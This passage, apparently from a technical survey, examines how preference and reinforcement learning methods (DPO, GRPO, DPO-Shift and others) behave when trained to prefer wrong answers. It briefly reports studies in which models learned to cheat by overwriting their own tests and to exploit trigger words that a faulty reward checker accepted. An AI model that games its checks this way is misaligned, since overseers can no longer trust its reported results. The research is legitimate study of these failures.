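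In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the preferred token started with a high probability, whereas in an inverted task the rejected answer starts with nearly all of it. The same analysis suggests that this protects the preferred answer early on. While "Paris" has nearly all the probability, any update that moves the model from "Paris" toward "Madrid" should make "Madrid" more likely. This protection weakens as "Paris" loses probability, so displacement could still appear around or after the reversal. Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning, so the preferred token may not need a high starting probability for it to occur.

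On multiple-choice questions, the experimenter can track the probabilities of the right answer ("Paris"), the preferred wrong answer ("Madrid") and everything else (such as "Lisbon") throughout training. A shift from "Madrid" to "Lisbon" is harmless if the task rewards any wrong answer, but a failure if it rewards only "Madrid". Ranking accuracy would not reveal this failure, because "Madrid" could still have a higher probability than "Paris".

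### Longer answers and other questions

For answers of several tokens, the internal states along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues summarized their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w is the sum of the model's internal states as it predicts each token of the preferred answer, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected answer, the score is

⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²,

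that is, the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the first. A higher score predicts more displacement. They tested this by training models on groups of 512 pairs taken from five points in the score's range. The groups' order by score exactly matched their order by displacement, and preferred answers gained probability in the low-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

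The CHES score can't help with single-token answers. The model predicts both answers in a pair from the same internal state, so H_w equals H_l and the score is always zero. The score should be more useful for trivia questions answered in full sentences. Writing right and wrong answers in the same style, as suggested earlier, may make their internal states more alike and increase displacement, so it would be worth computing the scores before training.

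Other pairs in the dataset can make displacement worse. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on a single pair also raised the probability of answers with a similar meaning. With many pairs, updates from one pair affected related answers in others, which the paper suggests may cause displacement. Razin and colleagues show that displacement gets worse when one question's preferred answer is another's rejected answer. An inverted task about capital cities could easily have this problem, because "Madrid" may be the preferred answer for France and must be the rejected answer for Spain. Using wrong answers that aren't correct for any other question in the set would avoid this.

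In the most serious example, Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests. They sampled two answers per request from each model and preferred refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO had to separate two very similar texts. Although the data rewarded only refusal and the loss went down as intended, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. An inverted task always pairs a right answer with a wrong one, so it shouldn't have this weakness.

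### Remedies for displacement

Razin and colleagues restored the refusals by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. The drop returned when they kept more than 15% of the pairs. Few experimenters would want to discard 85% of a dataset, and on an inverted task, discarding pairs would also change which questions the method had to reverse.

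*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, uses a curriculum that handles pairs according to their difficulty. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large set of chat comparisons, MixDPO did better than two methods that add a term to the DPO loss to counter displacement.

Another approach is to weaken the push against the rejected answer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's part of the DPO margin by a number f, usually a little below 1. The policy's part of the margin can then be rewritten as

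f × (log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)) + (1 − f) × log π(y_w),

which is a mixture of DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer. When they tried f = 1.05, which amounts to training slightly against the preferred answer, the model soon produced unreadable text.

The experiments used Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, trained on UltraFeedback and another chat dataset. A smaller f kept preferred answers more probable but separated the pairs less reliably. With Llama and f = 0.95, the perplexity of preferred answers in the test set was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Lower perplexity means the model assigns the answers higher probability. But this model scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, a chat test graded by a language model, slightly below DPO's 6.51. Llama trained with f = 0.9 scored 6.74.

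DPO-Shift probably would not help with an inverted task. It raises the preferred answer's probability more than DPO does only when training steps that raise one answer's probability also tend to raise the other's. This held for 71% of the UltraFeedback chat pairs that Yang and colleagues examined. In the lookup-table version of the Paris example, raising one answer's probability lowers the other's, so DPO-Shift would slightly slow the reversal.

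Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) emphasizes DPO's dependence on its starting model and proposes a two-level optimization to stabilize training. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to the implicit reward, which DPO does not normalize over answers outside the training pairs, and adds a penalty to correct this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty. It proves that a condition on the new penalty is necessary to resist displacement but doesn't prove that it is sufficient, and it tests only one penalty of this kind, on standard benchmarks. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses ambiguous pairs as hints about the direction of improvement instead of applying a margin loss to them. The next section covers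 another option, training on fresh samples from the policy.

### Is DPO equivalent to reward-based training?

The original argument for DPO was that it reaches the same optimum as RLHF without a reward model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that this holds only if the RLHF optimum ranks the preferred answer first. In the notation used here, the reward gap divided by β must exceed c. For the example pair, where c is 3.86, a reward gap of 1 meets this condition at β = 0.1 (1/0.1 = 10) but not at β = 0.5 (1/0.5 = 2). When h is positive but below c, the loss has improved but the policy still favors the rejected answer, and they argue that DPO can get stuck in this region.

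Yang and colleagues' condition is useful, but it seems to show when the two methods' shared optimum reverses the answer, not when the methods share an optimum. Chen and colleagues derive one formula for the optimum of both methods when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the formula doesn't require the condition. If the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5, both methods should stop at a shift of 2, with the right answer still ahead. When the labels come from a fixed key, the Bradley-Terry gap is infinite, so the condition always holds. The length of training then limits the reversal. The equivalence with a 1-or-0 reward fails for a different reason, since that reward has a finite gap.

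The claim about getting stuck also depends on β. Each DPO update is scaled by σ(−βh), which starts at one half for every pair. At the point of reversal in the example, this factor is 0.40 for β = 0.1, 0.13 for β = 0.5 and 0.02 for β = 1, so only the larger values of β would slow training badly.

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimization (CPO), which subtracts a margin from βh inside the DPO loss. The margin is proportional to 1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l), a sum of about 51 for the example pair. This sum can be extremely large for paragraph-long answers because their probabilities can be tiny, so the formula looks easier to use with short answers. In a second version, the margin nearly cancels the reference term when the reference model strongly favors the rejected answer. The loss then depends on the policy's own log-odds, as it did when Chen and colleagues set the reference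 weight to zero.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with CPO on UltraFeedback prompts had a win rate of 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, compared with 28.9% for DPO and 26.9% for IPO. CPO's 90% interval doesn't overlap with DPO's, but it does overlap with that of SimPO, which scored 30.0%. These results, like the main results for DPO-Shift and MixDPO, are for chat quality, so they don't establish that any of the three methods is better at reversing an answer the model is sure of.

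Gaikwad compared the losses algebraically. Ten of the 33 methods, including DPO, had the same underlying form, meaning they lead to the same preference order. IPO had a different form, and the analysis left out RLHF with PPO because it doesn't use a loss on pairs. Methods with the same form can still behave differently on an inverted task. For example, cDPO is in the same group as DPO but assumes that a small share of the labels is wrong. If that share is 10%, the cDPO loss is lowest when βh equals log 9, which at β = 0.1 means a shift of 22. That is more than enough to reverse the example pair, but the DPO loss has no such minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows.

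## What changes when the model trains on its own samples?

Fixed pairs supply a wrong answer at every step, even if the model would rarely give it, whereas on-policy training can reward a wrong answer only after the model produces it. Researchers have mostly found that fresh samples give better results than fixed ones, but on questions the model almost never gets wrong, fresh samples may contain nothing to learn from.

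### How GRPO uses a group of answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of unreliable reward checkers, give each answer's *advantage* as

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

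Suppose an inverted preference gives wrong answers a reward of 1 and right answers a reward of 0. If one of eight answers is wrong, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the wrong answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each right answer has an advantage of −0.38. If four are wrong, each wrong answer has an advantage of 1 and each right answer has an advantage of −1. If all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

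Replacing each reward r with 1 − r reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. Ordinary and inverted training therefore use the same groups to push the policy in opposite directions. So rewarding right answers to the same screened questions would hardly change a GRPO policy, which strengthens the case for a control run that requires some change.

### When every sample is right

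If the policy answers a question wrongly with probability e, a group of eight answers contains at least one wrong answer with probability 1 − (1 − e)^8. This probability is 7.7% when e is 1% and 0.8% when e is 0.1%. The group also needs at least one right answer, which matters once errors become common.

| Wrong answers from the policy | Groups of eight with both kinds | Useful groups among 500 questions |
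|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 4 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 39 |
| 10% | 57% | 285 |
| 50% | 99% | 496 |
| 90% | 57% | 285 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 39 |

DPO gets a usable pair from all 500 questions on its first pass, and the factor that scales its first update is one half no matter how rare the wrong answer is. A GRPO run would probably start slowly, speed up as errors spread from one question to others, and slow down again when few right answers remain. An experimenter who gave both methods the same number of steps might stop GRPO during its slow start and conclude that it can't reverse firm answers.

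If a model initially answers a question wrong 1% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 answers it wrong 99.6% of the time. That calculation covers every possible answer, but GRPO learns only from the answers it samples, so it may not reach the optimum in any practical number of steps.

Screening makes this worse because it removes the questions that on-policy methods can use. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 answers to each problem before training with GRPO and kept only problems with between 1 and 15 right answers. A screen for an inverted task keeps the problems that the model answered correctly every time, which the paper's filter discarded. A question with a 1% error rate has an 82% chance of passing such a screen with 20 samples, and a 15% chance of passing the paper's filter.

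Gupta and Joshi provide some direct evidence that the starting rate matters. In their arithmetic experiments, a deliberately faulty checker accepted wrong answers that contained a certain trigger. The loss of accuracy followed the product of how often the policy produced the trigger at the start and how much advantage the trigger brought. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because its advantage was too small.

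### Supplying the missing wrong answers

Larger groups help, but they take a lot of compute. For a 50% chance of including at least one wrong answer, a group needs 69 samples at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%.

A short phase of supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers takes less compute. If it raises the error rate to 10%, more than half the groups become useful. Every method in the comparison should then start from the fine-tuned model and use it as the reference. Otherwise, GRPO would get an advantage from the extra training. The fine-tuning also makes DPO's task easier, since it lowers the log-odds against a wrong answer from 4.6 to 2.2. Because the fine-tuning does part of the reversal, the experimenter should report the change from both the original model and the fine-tuned one.

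How well such a supervised phase works may depend on the model. Gupta and Joshi report a study of models that could cheat in training by overwriting their own tests. The researchers first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the others cheated little or not at all. Two of eight models learned to cheat without any such examples. An experimenter should therefore measure the error rate after the supervised phase instead of assuming a few examples were enough.

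Alternatively, one can add a prewritten wrong answer to every group. Grouped with seven right answers from the policy, it always has an advantage of 2.65. Because the policy did not produce this answer, the method is now partly offline. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Giving all methods the same wrong answers compares their loss functions, while having each method find its own compares complete training procedures, including their ability to discover rare answers. Both experiments are reasonable, and they could easily favor different methods.

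### Near and distant rewards in 2024

Researchers disagreed in 2024 about whether reinforcement learning was worth the extra effort or whether training on fixed data was enough. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues suspected that the answer depended on the distance between the model's usual answers and the rewarded ones, so they built artificial tasks in which they could set that distance.

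The simplest task was a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses an action and immediately receives a reward. The prompt was one token from a vocabulary of 100, and the answer was a sequence of ten tokens. Each token had a known score, and the reward was the average score of the ten tokens in the answer. In one version, the highest scores went to tokens that the starting policy rarely chose. In the other, they roughly matched the tokens it already preferred.

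Tajwar and colleagues varied the age of the samples used for training. In each round, they drew a batch of answers from the current policy and trained on it in small portions, so with a larger batch, more of the updates used outdated answers. Fresher samples sped up learning in both versions, but by much less when the policy already gave the high-scoring tokens high probability.

They also compared offline methods. Some only raise the probability of good answers. Others, including IPO, also lower the probability of bad ones, which the researchers call a *negative gradient*. IPO did better than the methods without a negative gradient, especially when the rewarded tokens were rare. Adding a penalty on bad answers to one of the weaker methods brought its performance close to IPO's. But when an answer was a single token and the rewards were near, imitating the best samples beat IPO.

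The researchers then trained language models on three tasks in which the reward depended only on the answer's length. They used a learned reward model for the on-policy methods and tracked the true reward by measuring length.

| Task | Rewarded answers | Preference data | Which methods did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shortest | Similar to the model's own answers | On-policy DPO |
| Mode Length | Those near the average length | Similar to the model's own answers | Little difference |
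| Skew Length | The shortest | Mostly cut very short | On-policy DPO |

In Min Length and Skew Length, offline DPO clearly beat supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. PPO learned faster from fresher samples, and the gap was larger in Skew Length. On-policy DPO, which samples answers from the current policy and ranks them with the reward model, beat both offline DPO and PPO. In Mode Length, neither fresh samples nor a negative gradient made much difference.

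Tajwar and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing *mode-covering* from *mode-seeking* training. Supervised fine-tuning is mode-covering because it trains the model to give some probability to every good answer in the data. On-policy methods and methods with a negative gradient are mode-seeking, so they can quickly move probability onto a few good answers. This makes them faster when the policy has to change a lot. For example, if "Madrid", "Lisbon" and "Vienna" are all acceptable wrong answers, a mode-seeking method could concentrate probability on "Madrid" and still get the full reward.

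The advantage of on-policy methods on the 2024 tasks may not extend to an inverted task, where the rewarded answers are very unlikely. The 2024 tasks gave partial credit for length, and two answers to the same prompt almost always differ in length. The policy therefore gets a direction for improvement from nearly every group of samples and can reach very short answers in small steps. With a fixed key, all the right answers to a question earn the same reward, so a group of eight right answers gives no direction. When the rewarded answers are far from what the policy usually produces, on-policy training probably has an advantage only while its samples still differ in reward.

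The models in these experiments were small by present standards, with 1.4 billion parameters in the main tests on chat data. A secondary finding was that training on each batch of samples more than once did not harm PPO, which could be useful when wrong answers are scarce. Even eight updates per batch did no harm, because PPO limits the influence of outdated samples. A second update helped a method that imitates the best of several samples, but many more updates made it worse.

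### Fresh samples or better labels?

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how fresh the samples need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the policy's latest weights to the model generating the answers. Offline DPO used answers from the starting model throughout, while online DPO copied the weights after every update. They also ran GRPO online. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the chat answers.

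| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% |

Refreshing the generator every ten updates worked nearly as well as refreshing it after every update. In mathematics, even refreshing it only every 100 updates gave 58.9% on Math500, and the choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than whether the samples were old or recent.

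The standard errors on Math500, 1.1 to 1.6 points, come from sampling 50 answers per problem, so they don't measure variation between training runs. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that answers in mathematics could suddenly become very short if the reference model stayed fixed, and they sometimes updated it along with the generator. When the reference model moves, β no longer limits the policy's distance from its starting point, which would matter a great deal in a comparison at matched β.

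Like GRPO, online DPO learns nothing from a prompt when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, because it needs one of each to form a pair. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such prompts, which they estimate made up about half of the NuminaMath prompts in each batch. On screened questions, they would have to skip nearly all of them.

*Iterative DPO* alternates between generating new answers in bulk and training on them. It usually beats offline DPO, but Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) question whether the fresh samples explain all of the improvement, because iterative DPO also trains a separate preference model to label the new answers, which offline DPO lacks. Their paper, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, reports controlled experiments designed to measure how much this model contributes.

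Zhang and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Offline and iterative DPO started from the same Pythia models, and a separate preference model learned from the same original pairs. The preference model was better than the DPO policy at picking the best and worst of several new answers. Zhang and colleagues then designed DP3O, an offline method that trains the policy partly on the preference model's estimated probabilities and never generates new answers.

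| Training | Win rate, clean labels | Win rate, 30% flipped | Win rate, 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

The win rates are averages over two opponents, the starting model and the preferred answers in the data. With clean labels, DP3O closed half the gap in win rate between offline and iterative DPO, and about a third of the gap in gold reward. It was still 4.7 points behind iterative DPO, though Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable. Better labels seem to explain part of iterative DPO's advantage, and fresh samples may well explain the rest.

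With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO finished far below the untrained model. Its preference model had learned little from such noisy data, and each round trained the policy on that model's mistakes. Offline DPO, which uses each noisy label only once, stayed close to its starting level.

An answer key removes the need for a preference model, since a program can label new answers as reliably as old ones. In the mathematics experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO beat offline DPO by five points on Math500 even though the same checker labeled the samples for both, so a better preference model can't explain the gap. DP3O should lose much of its advantage on an inverted task. Zhang and colleagues prove that true preference probabilities make the training objective less variable than yes-or-no labels do, but this benefit disappears when every true probability is 0 or 1, as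 with a fixed answer key.

### Inverted, random and majority-wrong rewards

Researchers have also given reinforcement learning deliberately false rewards, mostly to find out why such rewards sometimes improve a model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used three kinds of false reward with GRPO. *Inverted* rewards give 1 to incorrect answers and 0 to correct ones. *Random* rewards are decided by a coin toss for each answer. *Majority-wrong* rewards go to answers that match the model's most common answer, on questions where that answer is wrong.

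Majority-wrong rewards resemble an inverted preference, but they are much easier to learn from because the model already makes the rewarded mistake often. Random rewards also avoid the problem of rare samples, because eight coin tosses all match less than 1% of the time. Nearly every group of eight answers therefore changes the policy, even if all eight are right. On screened questions, a random-reward run would update the policy more often than an inverted one, and it could be used to check how much damage such updates do by themselves.

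To test inverted rewards on material the model can't have memorized, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. They trained on 700 problems of each length and kept 300 for validation. The answers had many decimal places, so the model almost never matched them exactly, and a yes-or-no reward made training unstable. They replaced it with partial credit:

1 − ½ × min(absolute error, 1) − ½ × min(relative error, 1).

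If the correct answer is 100, a reply of 100.4 scores about 0.80 and a reply of 150 scores 0.25.

With true rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 samples from the original model. With inverted rewards, its performance rapidly collapsed. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. The results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct were similar, except that it never beat the best of 16 samples from its original model.

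This shows that reinforcement learning can quickly make a model give fewer right answers when it makes many mistakes and they earn different rewards. The model may not have learned to prefer falsehoods, though, because almost any wildly wrong number earns the inverted reward, and a damaged model would also produce many of those.

### Why did random rewards seem to work?

By contrast, Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so researchers have looked for the cause of Qwen's gains in the training algorithm, the test and the model.

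Shao and colleagues, who reported these gains in 2025, attributed them to clipping. GRPO limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to 20% above or below its previous value. A token at 50% reaches the limits at 40% and 60%. A token at 85% would reach the upper limit only at 102%, so that limit never restricts it. According to this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen's mathematics models, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which often leads to the right answer.

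Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were probably in the model's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released in May 2025, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. They think a memorized answer already has a high probability, and that clipping raises it further when the model trains on random rewards.

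They also found that much of the gain came from a low starting score. Qwen's base model did considerably worse when they wrapped the questions in its official chat format, and training largely brought it back to its score without that format.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Random rewards often improved accuracy without clipping and could reduce it with clipping. They also calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less convincing than the runs, because random changes tend to cancel over many updates, while a small consistent bias adds up.

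Chen and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that contamination explains the gains from random rewards. Random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and they did not produce similar gains in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test problems. The Llama result is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, the model's base and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen model's lack of similar gains is harder to explain by memorization alone.

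Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If c of G answers are right, they calculate the expected loss of useful signal as

c × (G − c)/G.

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if fourteen are. However, the same formula gives the total useful signal that true rewards would have provided, so random rewards destroy all of it on average, whether the model is strong or weak. The calculation may explain why training is more stable for strong models, but it doesn't identify a source of improvement.

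The clean arithmetic test can't show which account is right, because its problems were difficult as well as new, and the contamination and strength accounts both predict no gain on such problems. A test with new problems that are fairly easy for the model would distinguish the two. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open and recommend that studies include random rewards as a baseline, use more than one model family, and test on problems newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

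### How much false reward can training absorb?

True, random and inverted rewards can be placed on one scale. Let a be the chance that the checker rewards an incorrect answer and b the chance that it rejects a correct one. If these errors are otherwise random, the useful signal in the rewards is proportional to

J = 1 − a − b.

| Rewards | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 40% flipped | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
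| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inverted | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The theory that Gupta and Joshi describe predicts slower learning when J is positive but below 1, aimless drift when J is zero, and falling accuracy when J is negative. It fits the results for some models. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Qwen's large gain from random rewards doesn't fit the theory either.

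At the start of an inverted task, checker errors can be more common than the policy's real mistakes, even if the checker is rarely wrong. If the policy is wrong 1% of the time and the checker rejects 2% of its right answers, as in the earlier example, about 15% of groups contain a rejected right answer, while only 7.7% contain a real mistake. The effects of random checker errors should largely cancel out, but the effects of errors that depend on format would not.

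The policy can also memorize false labels. Rahman and colleagues corrupted the labels of between 0% and 90% of their training problems. For Llama models trained on mathematics, the training reward followed nearly the same curve at every level of corruption, but performance on test problems declined once half or more of the labels were wrong. The policy had apparently learned the false labels almost as fast as the true ones. A rising reward on an inverted task could also mean that the policy has memorized the rewarded mistakes, so the held-out target questions are as necessary for reinforcement learning as for DPO.

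Supervised training beforehand changed this behavior. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on worked solutions that included explicit reasoning. With additional pretraining on mathematics, the model then generalized from noisy rewards, from very little data, and from rewards based on its own outputs. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. A supervised phase that helps GRPO find wrong answers may therefore also influence whether the model learns a general rule or memorizes. A phase built from one-sentence trivia answers looks more like the solutions-only training that failed.

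## What does the model learn besides the intended preference?

Preference training can teach a model anything that distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. A *spurious feature* is a property that accompanies the preferred answer in the training data but isn't the reason it is preferred. If the wrong answers in an inverted task are usually longer than the right ones, a model can match most of the labels just by preferring longer answers. Even without spurious features, learning to give wrong answers can change how a model behaves on unrelated questions.

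### A shortcut that reverses at test time

To find out whether a policy relies on a spurious feature, an experimenter can make the feature predict the labels in training and then reverse it in the test. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, built two tasks of this kind. In the first, each answer is the profile of an invented hotel, and the hotel with the higher utility is preferred. Utility is

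max(0, 10 − miles) + max(0, 10 − price/50) + star bonus + noise,

where miles is the distance from a convention center. The star bonus is 5 for hotels with three stars or more and −10 for the rest. One hotel in their example is 5.7 miles away, costs $101 and has 4.5 stars, so it scores 17.3 before noise. Its rival is 9 miles away, costs $452 and has 2.5 stars, which gives −8.0. The noise has a standard deviation of 2.5, and the two hotels in a pair always differ by at least 5 points, so the labels are unambiguous.

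The profiles also contain seven details that don't affect utility, such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees. In the training data, these details match the hotel's utility 85% of the time, so better hotels usually have newer buildings and larger lobbies. In one test set, better hotels usually have older buildings and smaller lobbies. In another, the details are unrelated to utility.

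Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 pairs. On new pairs resembling the training data, as in an ordinary held-out test, the model picked the better hotel 97.8% of the time. When they reversed the seven details, accuracy fell to 30.5%, well below chance.

The second task uses real pairs of safe and unsafe replies, with the safe reply always preferred. The researchers inserted small blue diamonds into both replies, using a sampling rule that gives the safe reply more diamonds in 97.5% of training pairs. A policy that only counted diamonds would therefore score 97.5% on similar pairs and 2.5% on the reversed ones.

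Their remedy is to add *ties*, pairs of answers with the same utility that differ only in spurious features. For hotels, they copied the better profile and replaced its seven irrelevant details with those of another hotel. A coin toss decided which version to label as preferred. If m is β × h for the two tied answers, the DPO loss averaged over both outcomes of the toss is

−½ × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

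This is smallest when m is zero, so training on a tie pushes the policy to treat the two versions alike. If the policy already does, the tie has no effect. Moya and colleagues therefore trained a policy without ties, measured m on 2,000 candidate ties, and kept those with the largest margins in either direction. They then trained a new policy from the start on the original pairs and the selected ties.

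| Accuracy after DPO | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, details unrelated to utility | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, details reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |

On the diamond task, 500 selected ties gave 68.4% accuracy on reversed pairs, compared with 59.3% for 500 random ties. Selection reduces the number of ties needed but requires an extra training run to find them. Ties can also lower accuracy on pairs where the shortcut works. With all 2,000 diamond ties, accuracy on pairs resembling the training data fell from 96.1% to 92.6%.

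The test with unrelated details is necessary because a policy that had learned to prefer old buildings and small lobbies would also do well on the reversed pairs. Even together, the two tests can miss that a policy still relies on the shortcut. When the researchers added all 2,000 ties by continuing to train the first hotel policy, its accuracy with unrelated details rose from 73.4% to 86.9%. But its average squared margin on new ties also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8, so it separated equally good hotels more strongly than before. The policy trained from the start averaged only 0.48.

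All these figures are reward accuracies, so the policy might still recommend the worse hotel in some of the pairs counted as correct. The main results are averages over three seeds on a model with about a billion parameters. In a single run, the larger Qwen3-4B relied more on the hotel details, with 12.7% accuracy on reversed pairs before any ties.

An inverted trivia task can use the same design. If length is the suspected shortcut, a tie could pair "Madrid" with "You would go to Madrid", since both are equally wrong. This works only for features someone has thought to check, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct ties for unknown features. They trained only with DPO, so their results don't show which preference-learning method is most prone to shortcuts.

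### What labels of right and wrong teach

A label can also have less influence than the experimenter expects. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on solutions that a smaller model from the same family wrote for 3,500 mathematics problems. Its four datasets differed in whether the preferred solutions and the rejected solutions were correct.

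Each of the four datasets slightly improved the model's average score on mathematics tests, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Training the model to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones helped most, and training it to prefer one incorrect solution to another helped least. Training it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones fell in between. The four scores were even closer together on science and other technical questions outside the training domain.

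| Preferred solution | Rejected solution | Score outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09% |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned mostly from the quality of the reasoning and less from the final answer. They found that 5,000 pairs with a large gap in reasoning quality were about as useful as a full set of 16,500. But this doesn't easily explain the gain from inverted pairs, where the preferred solution probably has worse reasoning on average. Part of the gain may come from their procedure. They used a very low learning rate and selected the best-performing checkpoint before training converged, and selecting a checkpoint this way can raise every score a little. The experiment is stronger evidence that the correctness labels had little effect under these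 conditions than that training a model to prefer mistakes improves its mathematics.

Inverted labels should affect trivia answers more than worked solutions. Two trivia answers may differ only in the wrong name, while the final answer in a worked solution is a small part of the long text that DPO compares. An experimenter who inverts the labels on long solutions should therefore check that the policy's final answers change.

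The same paper also shows that two methods can learn different things from the same preferred answers. Lee and colleagues paired solutions from two weak models and labeled the stronger model's solution as preferred, without checking whether either was correct. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred solutions made Nemotron-8B worse, because it learned to imitate a weaker model. DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as DPO on verified solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Supervised fine-tuning copies everything about the preferred answers, including flaws that the rejected answers share, whereas DPO responds mostly to the differences between them. If the right and wrong trivia answers have the same style, DPO should therefore pick up less of that style than supervised fine-tuning.

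Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) had already trained on pairs of wrong answers in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, to test whether a model could improve on problems for which nobody had a correct answer. They used DPO to train Llama3-8B to prefer the less wrong answer in each pair. In a shortest-path problem whose best route has length 5, for example, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. The share of correct answers rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points across four tasks and the various ways they chose the pairs.

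The effect depended heavily on the task. On shortest-path problems, training the model on pairs of its own wrong answers raised its accuracy from 14.2% to 29.2%, while training it to prefer right answers to wrong ones raised it only to 15.3%. On a puzzle about facts, training it to prefer right answers to wrong ones raised accuracy from 55.5% to 80.5%, far above anything achieved with pairs of wrong answers.

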